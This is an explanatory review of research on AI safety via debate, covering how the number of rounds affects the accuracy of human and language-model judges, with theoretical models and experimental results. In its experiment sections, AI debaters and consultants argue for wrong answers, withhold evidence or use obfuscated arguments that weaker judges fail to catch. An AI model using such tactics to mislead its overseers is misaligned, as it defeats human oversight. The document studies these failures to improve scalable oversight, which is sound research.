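# Experimental evidence on how the length and depth of AI debates affect judge accuracy

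## What debate is and how more depth could help or hurt

AI safety via debate is a way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposing sides of a question before a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are, and the judge picks a winner. The judge may be a person or another AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their version, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case.

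Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. The debaters improve by playing against copies of themselves, with the judge's verdicts as their reward. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiment. If the claim holds, the best way to win is to give a true answer and defend it well. The limit on statements matters because each added exchange gives an honest debater another chance to expose a falsehood, but also gives both debaters another chance to make a mistake.

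### Why the judge is the weaker party

Training an AI system on a task takes feedback on its performance, and for many tasks that feedback has to come from human judgement, which is slow and expensive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, gives the example of a model that drafts laws. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, wrote bills that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them did not know how much. Training such a model by direct feedback would require expert lawyers to check every draft for similar hidden grants of power. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research agent that computes statistics for hundreds of subgroups in a dataset and then builds its analysis around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output of such a project very hard to judge.

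Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Debate might ease it because judging between two experts can take less skill than doing their work. Judging can also take less reading than the transcript's length suggests. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that number to be small.

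In the laboratory, experimenters have to create the gap between judge and debaters themselves. One way is to let the debaters see a text or picture that the judge cannot see, so that extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. Another is to use a smaller model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They reason that developers may well use each generation of models to supervise the next. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, and a human supervising a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

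Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer and the judge does not know whether to trust the adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a simpler baseline, in which the judge sees only the answer. Consultancy is especially useful for questions about depth because experimenters can lengthen it too. If a longer consultancy and a longer debate raise accuracy equally, the gain comes from the extra text rather than the opposition. The paper also distinguishes judged debate from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem and then vote, with no judge and no requirement that anyone defend a side.

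### Rounds, turns, levels and evidence

"Depth" is a loose word, and experimenters have varied at least four things that go by it.

The most familiar measure of depth is the number of rounds in a single running transcript. A turn is one contribution by one debater, and a round is one contribution from each. A debater can return in the fourth round to a mistake from the first. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this kind of debate as one linear dialogue with no explicit tree of claims, in which the judge weighs the entire argument without having to settle on a single crux. Anthropic expected this to make the process less brittle, but also expected some questions to take an extremely large amount of resources to resolve.

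Some protocols add one turn at a time, so a debate can end partway through a round. Kenton and colleagues use a proposer-critic debate, in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. They compare a solution alone, a solution followed by a critique, and a solution followed by a critique and a rebuttal, which have one, two and three turns. They describe the step from two turns to three as an additional debate round, but only one side speaks in it, so the full debate has one and a half rounds. Each added turn lengthens the debate and also changes who speaks last.

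A recursive debate has levels, and each step moves down from a claim to one of the subclaims that support it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with code review. One debater submits a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function to show that the value is right. The second disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library called there does not behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the program.

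The debaters never discussed the other functions, inputs or library calls. The tree of possible objections may be enormous, but a debate follows only one path through it. If an argument has 100 steps and each unfolds into 100 smaller ones, the debaters in a two-level debate write out 200 steps, while a full account would need 10,000. But a debater who challenges a sound step has usually lost the chance to challenge the flawed one.

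Critiques can also be layered. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a critic comments on two candidate answers, the next critic comments on the first critiques, and so on. Unlike in code review, where some material drops out of view, each new critic still sees the answers and all the earlier critiques, so early mistakes should be easier to correct.

Depth can also mean the number of pieces of evidence the judge sees. In the 2018 image experiment, the debaters showed the judge one pixel per turn and made no arguments beyond the label each had claimed at the start. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled this idea mathematically as "feature debate", in which each turn reveals the true value of one feature of the world. More turns give the judge more information, so accuracy could well rise even if the debaters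 picked their evidence at random. A rise in accuracy with more turns in such a game is therefore weaker evidence that argument helps the judge than the same rise in a debate where the judge gains no new facts.

### Whose accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Proposer accuracy is the share on which the first debater's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. Judge accuracy matters most to a judge who wants help with a decision today. A developer who uses debate in training and then deploys the proposer alone cares more about proposer accuracy. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, points out in its 2026 post *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* that proposer accuracy can rise without any rise in judge accuracy, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

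The judge's accuracy can even fall as the proposer's accuracy rises. Suppose a harsh judge accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training pushes the proposer towards the truth. When the proposer is right half the time, the judge's verdicts are correct on 65% of questions. When the proposer is right 90% of the time, the same judge is correct on only 45%, because most answers are now right and the judge rejects 60% of right answers. Kenton and colleagues guard against this by reporting the proposer's accuracy separately and scoring the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between verdict and truth that depends less than plain accuracy on the mix of right and wrong answers.

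Judge accuracy after a debate also needs to be compared with accuracy before it, because a judge who is correct on 85% of questions afterward may have been correct on just as many beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore records the judge's answer both before and after the debate. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The final figures alone would not show that the two judges started almost level. On a curve of accuracy against depth, the judge's accuracy before the debate is the point at depth zero.

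### Why more depth should help

The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the human judge's limited ability as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

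With no debate, the judge can settle only the problems it can solve by itself, the class P. With one turn, from a single adviser, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as a completed sudoku is; that is the class NP. Two turns bring in an opponent. Alice offers an answer x, Bob offers an objection y, and Alice wins if the judge's program H still accepts after hearing both. With perfect play Alice wins the debate on question q exactly when

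∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, when there is an answer that survives every objection. Complexity theorists call this class Σ₂P. Choosing a holiday is an everyday case. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice names one, and Bob wins by naming a better one, so Alice is safe only if she names the best. The judge never has to look at the full list. (Irving and colleagues call this a two-round debate; with one turn from each debater, it is a single round in the sense used above.)

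Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the judge decide problems in the next class of a hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly, if the game has a reasonable limit on its moves, and counting a huge collection of objects when each one is easy to check.

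The counting example shows how a debate uses depth. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob picks again. After twenty levels they are arguing about a single number, and the judge has only had to do some addition and make one easy check of whether that number is prime. If the debate stopped after nineteen levels, two numbers would remain, and a judge who could test only one might not be able to settle the dispute.

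Kovařík and Carey make that last point exact for feature debate. If the answer depends on N features, N rounds are enough, since either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, N rounds can leave the outcome maximally wrong. For example, if the claim is that all K features are present, the honest debater has to reveal all K without the liar's help. If the question is whether the number of features present is odd or even, the judge's belief stays at one half until the last feature is known, so accuracy stays flat as depth increases and then jumps. Across a set of questions that need different depths, average accuracy should rise gradually. The rise is smoother in a variant of the model where later details matter less and less to the answer, because even a short debate then gets close to the truth.

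The optimal-play account predicts that accuracy rises with depth and levels off once every question in the set has the depth it needs. It also allows accuracy to swing before that point. Kovařík and Carey describe a judge who strongly expects each feature to be absent, but every turn reveals one that is present. On the odd-or-even question, this judge confidently switches sides after every turn, so the measured accuracy depends on whether the debate stops on an odd or even turn. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after different statements, and treating a verdict that still swings at the end as a sign that the debate is not working.

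### Why more depth might hurt

All of this assumes perfect play, which no real debater achieves. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly perfect debaters would be nearly honest and useful, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". The outcome with imperfect debaters depends on the per-step error, which is the chance that a debater makes a mistake at one step by stating something false, missing a flaw or choosing the wrong subclaim. Most of all, it depends on whether later steps can correct these mistakes. Two small models with invented numbers illustrate the range of outcomes.

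In the model without repair, the debate comes out right only if every step does. Let the per-step error be e, the same at each step and independent of what went before. Then the chance that all d steps are right is

(1 − e)^d.

With e = 0.05, the formula gives 0.90 at d = 2 and 0.60 at d = 10. It is well known from an argument about language models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the version in which each step is a token (a word or piece of a word). With an error rate of 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be entirely correct.

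Recursive debate is where this model fits most naturally, because a debater who goes down the wrong branch has left the flaw behind. It can happen to a debater who plays as well as anyone could. The protocol of Li and colleagues has an example. Alice makes a claim that is true if most published papers support it, and says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half really support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on her list of supporters. Bob picks one paper from that list at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of landing on a false entry. Suppose that the dispute about that paper unfolds in the same way, and the next one too. After three levels his guaranteed chance of still being on the trail of a falsehood is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. (The odds can be far worse against an obfuscated argument,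 one with a fatal flaw that neither side can efficiently locate.)

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose running the debate many times. About 190 runs would give Bob a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking everything would take far more work, because with 99 papers at each level, the full tree has almost a million endpoints. An experiment that runs only one debate per question can therefore show accuracy falling sharply with each level, even where the protocol works well when used as its designers intend.

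The other model allows repair. Think of the answer that the judge would give if the debate stopped now. In each round a right position turns wrong with chance e and a wrong one turns right with chance r. If the share of right positions after round t is a(t), then

a(t + 1) = (1 − e) · a(t) + r · (1 − a(t)),

and whatever the starting share, it settles at r/(e + r). With e = 0.05 and r = 0.20 the plateau is 0.80. It is easy to see why it stays there: out of 100 positions 80 are right, of which 4 go wrong in the next round, and 20 are wrong, of which 4 get put right.

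Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this equation for language models that revise their own answers. They estimated the two chances from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across eight models and eight datasets. When they deliberately changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. This is good evidence that the equation can describe a real process, but it isn't evidence about debate because the models had no opponent and no judge.

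With the same values of e and r, the chance of being right develops as follows.

| Depth | No repair | Repair, starting at 1.00 | Repair, starting at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model without repair predicts that accuracy keeps falling for as long as the debate continues. This is error compounding in the strict sense, because the fall comes from mistakes that accumulate without being corrected. The repair model predicts that accuracy levels off at 0.80. With the same debaters making the same mistakes, a judge who starts at chance on a two-answer question rises towards that level, and one who starts near certainty falls towards it. Rising accuracy therefore does not prove that the debaters are reliable. Nor does a fall by itself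 show compounding, which is only one of several possible causes.

It is hard to tell the models apart using short debates. At depth 2, the no-repair curve and the repair curve that starts at 1.00 differ by one percentage point, and by the usual sample-size formula it would take more than ten thousand questions per condition to detect that reliably. At depth 10 the gap is 21 points, and a hundred questions per condition would be enough. But the gap nearly disappears if each question has only two possible answers, because a debate that has gone wrong still ends in the right verdict about half the time by luck. This raises the no-repair figure at depth 10 from 0.60 to 0.80, close to the repair model's 0.81. The two would differ clearly only at greater depth, as the no-repair figure continues to fall towards 0.50.

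Both models treat all steps alike, which is doubtful. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that a small share of the tokens in language-model output carries most of the risk of error, so reliability depends much more on the number of key decisions than on total length. If only three of a debate's ten steps are decisive, the chance of making no error on them at e = 0.05 is 0.86, compared with 0.60 if all ten are decisive. They base their argument on other researchers' findings about tokens, though, and nobody has counted the decisive steps in a debate this way.

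Earlier mistakes may also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model, not fitted to data, in which earlier errors stay in the text that a language model reads and raise the failure rate of later steps. With a base rate of 0.05 and a modest carry-over of 0.1, the tenth step fails about 12% of the time. This doesn't change the formula (1 − e)^d, which only follows debates in which nothing has gone wrong yet, but it does affect the repair model. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, each model had only its latest answer to work from at each revision, whereas a debate transcript keeps every earlier mistake in view of both debaters and the judge. If those mistakes raise e and lower r as the rounds go by, the plateau will start to decline.

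## Debates of different lengths judged by people

People have judged debates of one, two and three rounds, and debates that went on until the judge had heard enough. Most experiments either fixed one length for every debate or let the length vary freely. Only one collected verdicts from the same judges before and after an added round, and the added round made no reliable difference.

### From one round to two

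*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these experiments. The experiment used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers. For each question, one argument defended the correct answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three extracts from the story. Each side made one argument and neither replied to the other, which the paper calls a "single turn" and this report counts as one round.

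The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question, during which they could search the story but not read it through. The experimenters compared judges' accuracy with the story alone, with the story and the extracts, and with the story, extracts and arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both extracts and arguments. They also did best with extracts and no arguments on the remaining questions.

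Lack of reading time does not seem to explain this. Most judges answered before the 90 seconds ran out, and pilot runs with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy. Every ten extra words in an argument made a judge about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, but this didn't help judges because arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. Parrish and colleagues suspected that judges needed rebuttals. The two arguments had been written independently, so neither exposed the other's weaknesses.

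In a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments, making a two-round debate. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group of 32, gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes with the story each time. In a comparison condition, they also gave two verdicts but saw only the story and extracts.

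Judges could abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and the experimenters later raised that threshold to 75%. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong verdicts; the rest were abstentions.

| Abstaining pays below | Material | Correct, 1st verdict | Correct, 2nd verdict | Wrong, 1st verdict | Wrong, 2nd verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
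| 60% sure | With arguments | 72.8 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| 60% sure | Without arguments | 74.8 | 74.8 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| 75% sure | With arguments | 60.6 | 64.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 75% sure | Without arguments | 63.3 | 66.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

With the lower threshold, the results barely changed. With the higher one, correct verdicts rose by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments, but they also rose by 3.4 points on the second attempt among judges who saw no arguments. The share of wrong verdicts stayed the same in both conditions, so the judges mainly abstained less on the second look. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves 0.7 points for the second round, and the same calculation at the lower threshold gives −0.6. A statistical test that excluded abstentions found no effect of the arguments or of the second look.

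Poor counter-arguments would be an easy explanation, but the writers seem to have done their job. When members of the research team rated a sample, they found that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the other side. On a ten-point scale of quality, the opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and the counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The honest side's lead may therefore have grown a little in the second round, as the theory of debate would predict, without any benefit to the judges. (Two people rating the same text typically differed by more than a point, so the growth may be noise.)

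With only sixteen judges, the experiment cannot rule out that the rebuttal raised accuracy by several points. The judges were also right about three quarters of the time without any arguments, because they had the story and its most relevant passages. The experiment shows that one rebuttal does little for judges who can check the source, and debate is not meant for such judges.

### Debates that the judge ends

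In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the harder QuALITY questions and let judges see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. They then took turns writing up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software had checked against the story. After each round, the judge reported a probability for each answer and could ask questions. The judge then either ended the debate or asked for another round.

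Extra rounds had a price. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A judge who is undecided between the two answers expects a score of −1. For that judge another round pays off if it will raise a well-founded confidence from 50% to about 63%. At 90% confidence a rise of two points is enough. Judges received hourly pay whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average.

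Michael and colleagues also tested consultancy in the same set-up. The adviser defended the correct answer half of the time and always had twice as much space per round as each debater. They also ran both debate and consultancy with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Setting | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
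| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The two GPT-4 settings did not differ significantly from each other or from the human ones.

The consultancies lasted longer than the debates and showed the judge more of the story, an average of 5.8% of the text against 3.5%. The advantage of debate therefore can't come from having more argument or evidence. A judge needs less evidence to accept a claim that has survived a motivated critic. In consultancy, the judge had to draw out the unfavourable evidence without an opponent's help, and in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, a dishonest consultant had withheld it.

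The GPT-4 debates give another reason not to treat all rounds as equal, since a round that repeats earlier material gives the judge little new to weigh. They ran about one round longer than the human debates, but 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated quotations it had already used, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

Michael and colleagues do not report how judge accuracy in the human debates varied with the number of rounds, but they do analyze the roughly 25 wrong verdicts. A quarter of these came from debates that the judge had ended after a single round, and another 8% came right after the judge had switched sides, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. They conclude that judges often stopped too early, and suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

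This is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. To tell whether one-round debates were especially error-prone, we also need the number of correct verdicts that came after one round. If a quarter of all the debates ended after one round, then those debates went wrong exactly as often as the rest.

In one of the published transcripts, a longer debate corrected the judge's verdict. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells weapons to some Cubans, and the correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. The judge initially gave this answer a 50% probability, then lowered it to 30% after the first round because the honest debater's quotations seemed irrelevant. If the debate had ended there, the judge would have chosen the wrong answer. In the second round, the honest debater explained how the quotations fitted the plot, and the judge moved to 60%. The third round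 introduced a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge noticed that the other debater had never contested this evidence and finished at 99%. The researchers picked this transcript because it was interesting, so it illustrates repair in the sense of the earlier model but does not show how common repair is.

These debates showed little sign of the opposite process, in which mistakes accumulate. Debaters did make mistakes, and in 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the honest side failed to use important evidence. But the researchers described only 4% of those debates as hard to follow, and obfuscated arguments, which had troubled earlier human debates with a recursive structure, were not a significant problem. Debates also averaged only 2.7 rounds, so errors had little time to build up.

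### Why judge-ended debates cannot be sorted by length

Comparing judge accuracy between debates with different numbers of rounds would be misleading here, because the judge's uncertainty helps determine how long these debates last.

Suppose a judge hears debates on 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The easy questions need only one round, and the judge stops there with 90% accuracy. On the hard questions, the judge would be right only 50% of the time after one round, but asks for two more and reaches 70%. The extra rounds make no debate worse and raise overall accuracy from 70% to 80%. But because the judge extends only the debates on hard questions, accuracy is still lower in the three-round debates than in the one-round debates, which could be mistaken for error compounding.

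The bias can also run the other way, because some judges stop when they have given up. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues' participants concluded that a judge who was learning little from GPT-4 should consider ending the session with low confidence. Hasty or careless judges may stop early as well. Such early stops would lower judges' accuracy in short debates for reasons unrelated to the number of rounds. And since judges differed a good deal in skill (the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged), a comparison by length may partly reflect differences between judges.

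Adjusting statistically for question difficulty would help only partly, because it would not capture how difficult each debate seemed to its judge. The probabilities that judges reported after every round are more promising, because they allow comparisons between rounds of the same debate, with the same question and judge. Michael and colleagues used these probabilities to check whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy, but did not plot accuracy by round. Even that plot would lose easy cases in later rounds, since its third point could include only debates that someone had chosen to extend twice. Experimenters could avoid this problem by assigning the number of rounds at random, or by recording the judge's verdict at the chosen stopping point and continuing the debate regardless.

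In a pilot, Michael and colleagues let debates run until both sides agreed to stop. The debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been.

### Whether the extra rounds made the difference

In the QuALITY experiments, debate failed with one or two rounds and worked when it was open-ended. Michael and colleagues list length among the possible reasons for their better result, but they also warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

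| | One round | Two rounds | Until the judge stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | Full text, 90 seconds | Full text, up to 5 minutes per verdict | Debaters' quotations only |
| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round |
| Who judged | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | Participants who also debated |
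| Accuracy without arguments | About 73% | About 75% | About 50%, before the debate |
| Accuracy with arguments | About 72% | About 72% | 84% |

(The two-round column uses the lower threshold for abstaining.)

The most important difference is probably that Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges. In 91% of their debates, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%, close to a pure guess. Parrish and colleagues' judges had far less room to improve. They could also search the story, so unlike judges who saw only the debate, they could ignore the arguments and still have evidence to go on. A quarter of the crowdworkers who answered a survey in the first study said that they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

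Verified quotations were a smaller change than they seem, because the extracts in the earlier studies were also genuine and judges could click on them to see the surrounding text. But with the story hidden, quotations became the judge's only hard evidence. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw the quotations without the arguments, so the rise from about 50% to 84% combines the effects of both. In the one-round study, the extracts alone had helped judges.

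Practice and interaction probably mattered too. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the correct answer after each debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They could also ask for a particular passage or tell a debater which point remained unclear, as the judge of the Pashkov debate did. In the pilot debates without such questions, judges sometimes remained confused about basic points. An extra round in which debaters address the judge's doubts therefore differs from one written in advance.

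The expected length of a debate could also matter. In an open-ended debate, either side may have to defend any claim in the next round, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this threat discourages lying from the start. The two-round study had no such threat. It reused opening arguments that people had written for the one-round study without expecting a reply, and nobody had to answer the counter-arguments. If this explanation is right, a debate that happens to end after two rounds may be more informative than one that everybody knew would end there, so the number of rounds held would be the wrong thing to measure.

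Parrish and colleagues came close to separating the effect of debate length from the effect of access to the story. In the pilot for their second study, judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, both before they could read the story. They used the pilot to select judges and set time limits, and did not report accuracy for those two verdicts. Without that comparison, the idea that short debates fail and long ones work explains the results no better than the idea that debate helps judges who cannot look up the answer.

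### Three fixed rounds with language models arguing

In later studies with human judges, the debaters were usually language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with a baseline of 60%. Two more recent studies used factual claims instead of stories and fixed every debate at three rounds.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In the debates, judges heard two copies of GPT-4o argue and could question them in each round. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% beforehand to 70.1% afterwards. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both formats had three rounds, so this comparison is better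 controlled than the one in Michael and colleagues' study, although a debate still contained six contributions from the models and a consultancy only three.

The second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, appeared in October 2026 and analyzed 507 human judgments. The debated claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in turns of up to 100 words. Each participant took part in only one session, so no one could learn from earlier debates how to judge later ones.

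Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). About 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

Three rounds of debate did improve accuracy, but the low starting accuracy makes the gain look larger. Accuracy started low because the researchers had chosen believable falsehoods and recruited many people who held a false general belief about the topic. Among those people, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while among people with a correct general belief it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. With 92 judges, the final overall accuracy of 57.6% is still within the range that guessing could produce, so debate did not make the group reliable.

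Neither study varied the length of the debate. Both measured accuracy only before the debate and after three rounds, so they cannot show whether the first round produced the whole effect or whether the third reversed some of it. The 2026 study instead varied how people judged. In one condition, two to four participants read the debate and then discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading and was 62.2% after the discussion. Combining the separate verdicts of three judges worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They formed these groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the gain required no extra argument.

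Another condition came closer to adding rounds. After the debate, each participant joined a chat with two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model argued for one of the two statements, in up to three contributions of at most 50 words each. The judge therefore saw a second, shorter debate on the same question and could take part in it. Of 105 people, 57 were right before the chat and 60 after it. Nine switched from a wrong answer to the right one and six did the reverse, a difference well within chance. A longer exchange between the original debaters might have had a different result, because the chat used new models and their contributions were brief.

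## Language-model debates run for different numbers of rounds

When language models replace the human debaters and judges, experimenters can run debates on the same questions at several fixed lengths instead of letting the judge decide when to stop. Two teams did this in 2024, and a third removed the rebuttals from its debates in 2026. All three used debaters that were prompted but not trained to debate. None of the teams found that added rounds reliably made judges more accurate, and in one experiment a weak judge became less accurate as rounds were added.

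### Up to six rounds on QuALITY

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports the earlier of the 2024 sweeps. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set used in the studies with human debaters, and the judge could not see the story. Best-of-N sampling was used to make the debaters more persuasive. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so the first round contained only opening arguments and replies began in the second.

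The debates ran for up to six rounds. Language-model judges did best after only one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as the debates grew longer, but the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, fell significantly after the second round. In the study's main comparison, which used three rounds, judge accuracy reached 76% with debate and 48% without it. One or two rounds worked at least as well as three, so nearly all of that gain must have come early. (With 400 questions and accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about two points, so the sweep could have missed small changes from one length to the next.)

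The word limit applied to each argument, not to the whole transcript. Debaters aimed for 100 words per turn, and the experimenters rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Their figure of 900 words per transcript is the maximum for three rounds. Under the same limit, six rounds could reach 1,800 words, so the longest debates gave judges up to six times as much to read as the shortest.

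The debaters were equally good whichever model judged them, so a build-up of mistakes over six rounds should have lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy too, unless it could spot mistakes that GPT-3.5-Turbo missed. The researchers attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline to its inability to deliberate as the rounds go on. They also advise against using weak judges in general, because trivial features of one side's argument easily mislead such judges.

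Consultancy showed the opposite trend, with accuracy rising as the number of rounds increased. Advisers became less persuasive with more rounds whether they were defending the right answer or the wrong one, but accuracy can still rise if persuasiveness falls more for the wrong answer. For example, suppose a judge accepts 95% of advisers defending the right answer and 80% of those defending the wrong one. If there are equally many of each, the judge is correct 57.5% of the time. If the two rates drop to 90% and 65%, accuracy rises to 62.5%. The researchers suspect that asking questions made the judge less deferential. The judge questioned the adviser between rounds but did not question the debaters, so the two setups differed in more than the presence of an opponent. Consultancy also had more room to improve, since its accuracy was only 54% in the main comparison.

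### Why the extra rounds did not help

The researchers suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to language-model judges as the rounds continue. This nearly restates the result, because judge accuracy in a debate between two answers is the share of debates that the right side wins. A fall in accuracy therefore means that the wrong side is winning more often. The suggestion would explain the fall only if an independent measure of persuasiveness also rose.

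During best-of-16 sampling, GPT-4-Turbo scored how persuasive each candidate argument was. The wrong debater's scores fell over successive rounds and the right debater's rose, which suggests that the wrong side did not become more convincing as debates went on. But GPT-4-Turbo always read the candidate argument next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right. In the first round it therefore saw only one side's case, while in later rounds it could also read the opponent's real arguments from earlier rounds. Some of the shift may come from seeing the other side's case at all, which the final judge does even in a one-round debate. The scores also come from the stronger model, whose accuracy as a judge held up, so they do not show whether GPT-3.5-Turbo found the wrong side more convincing in later rounds.

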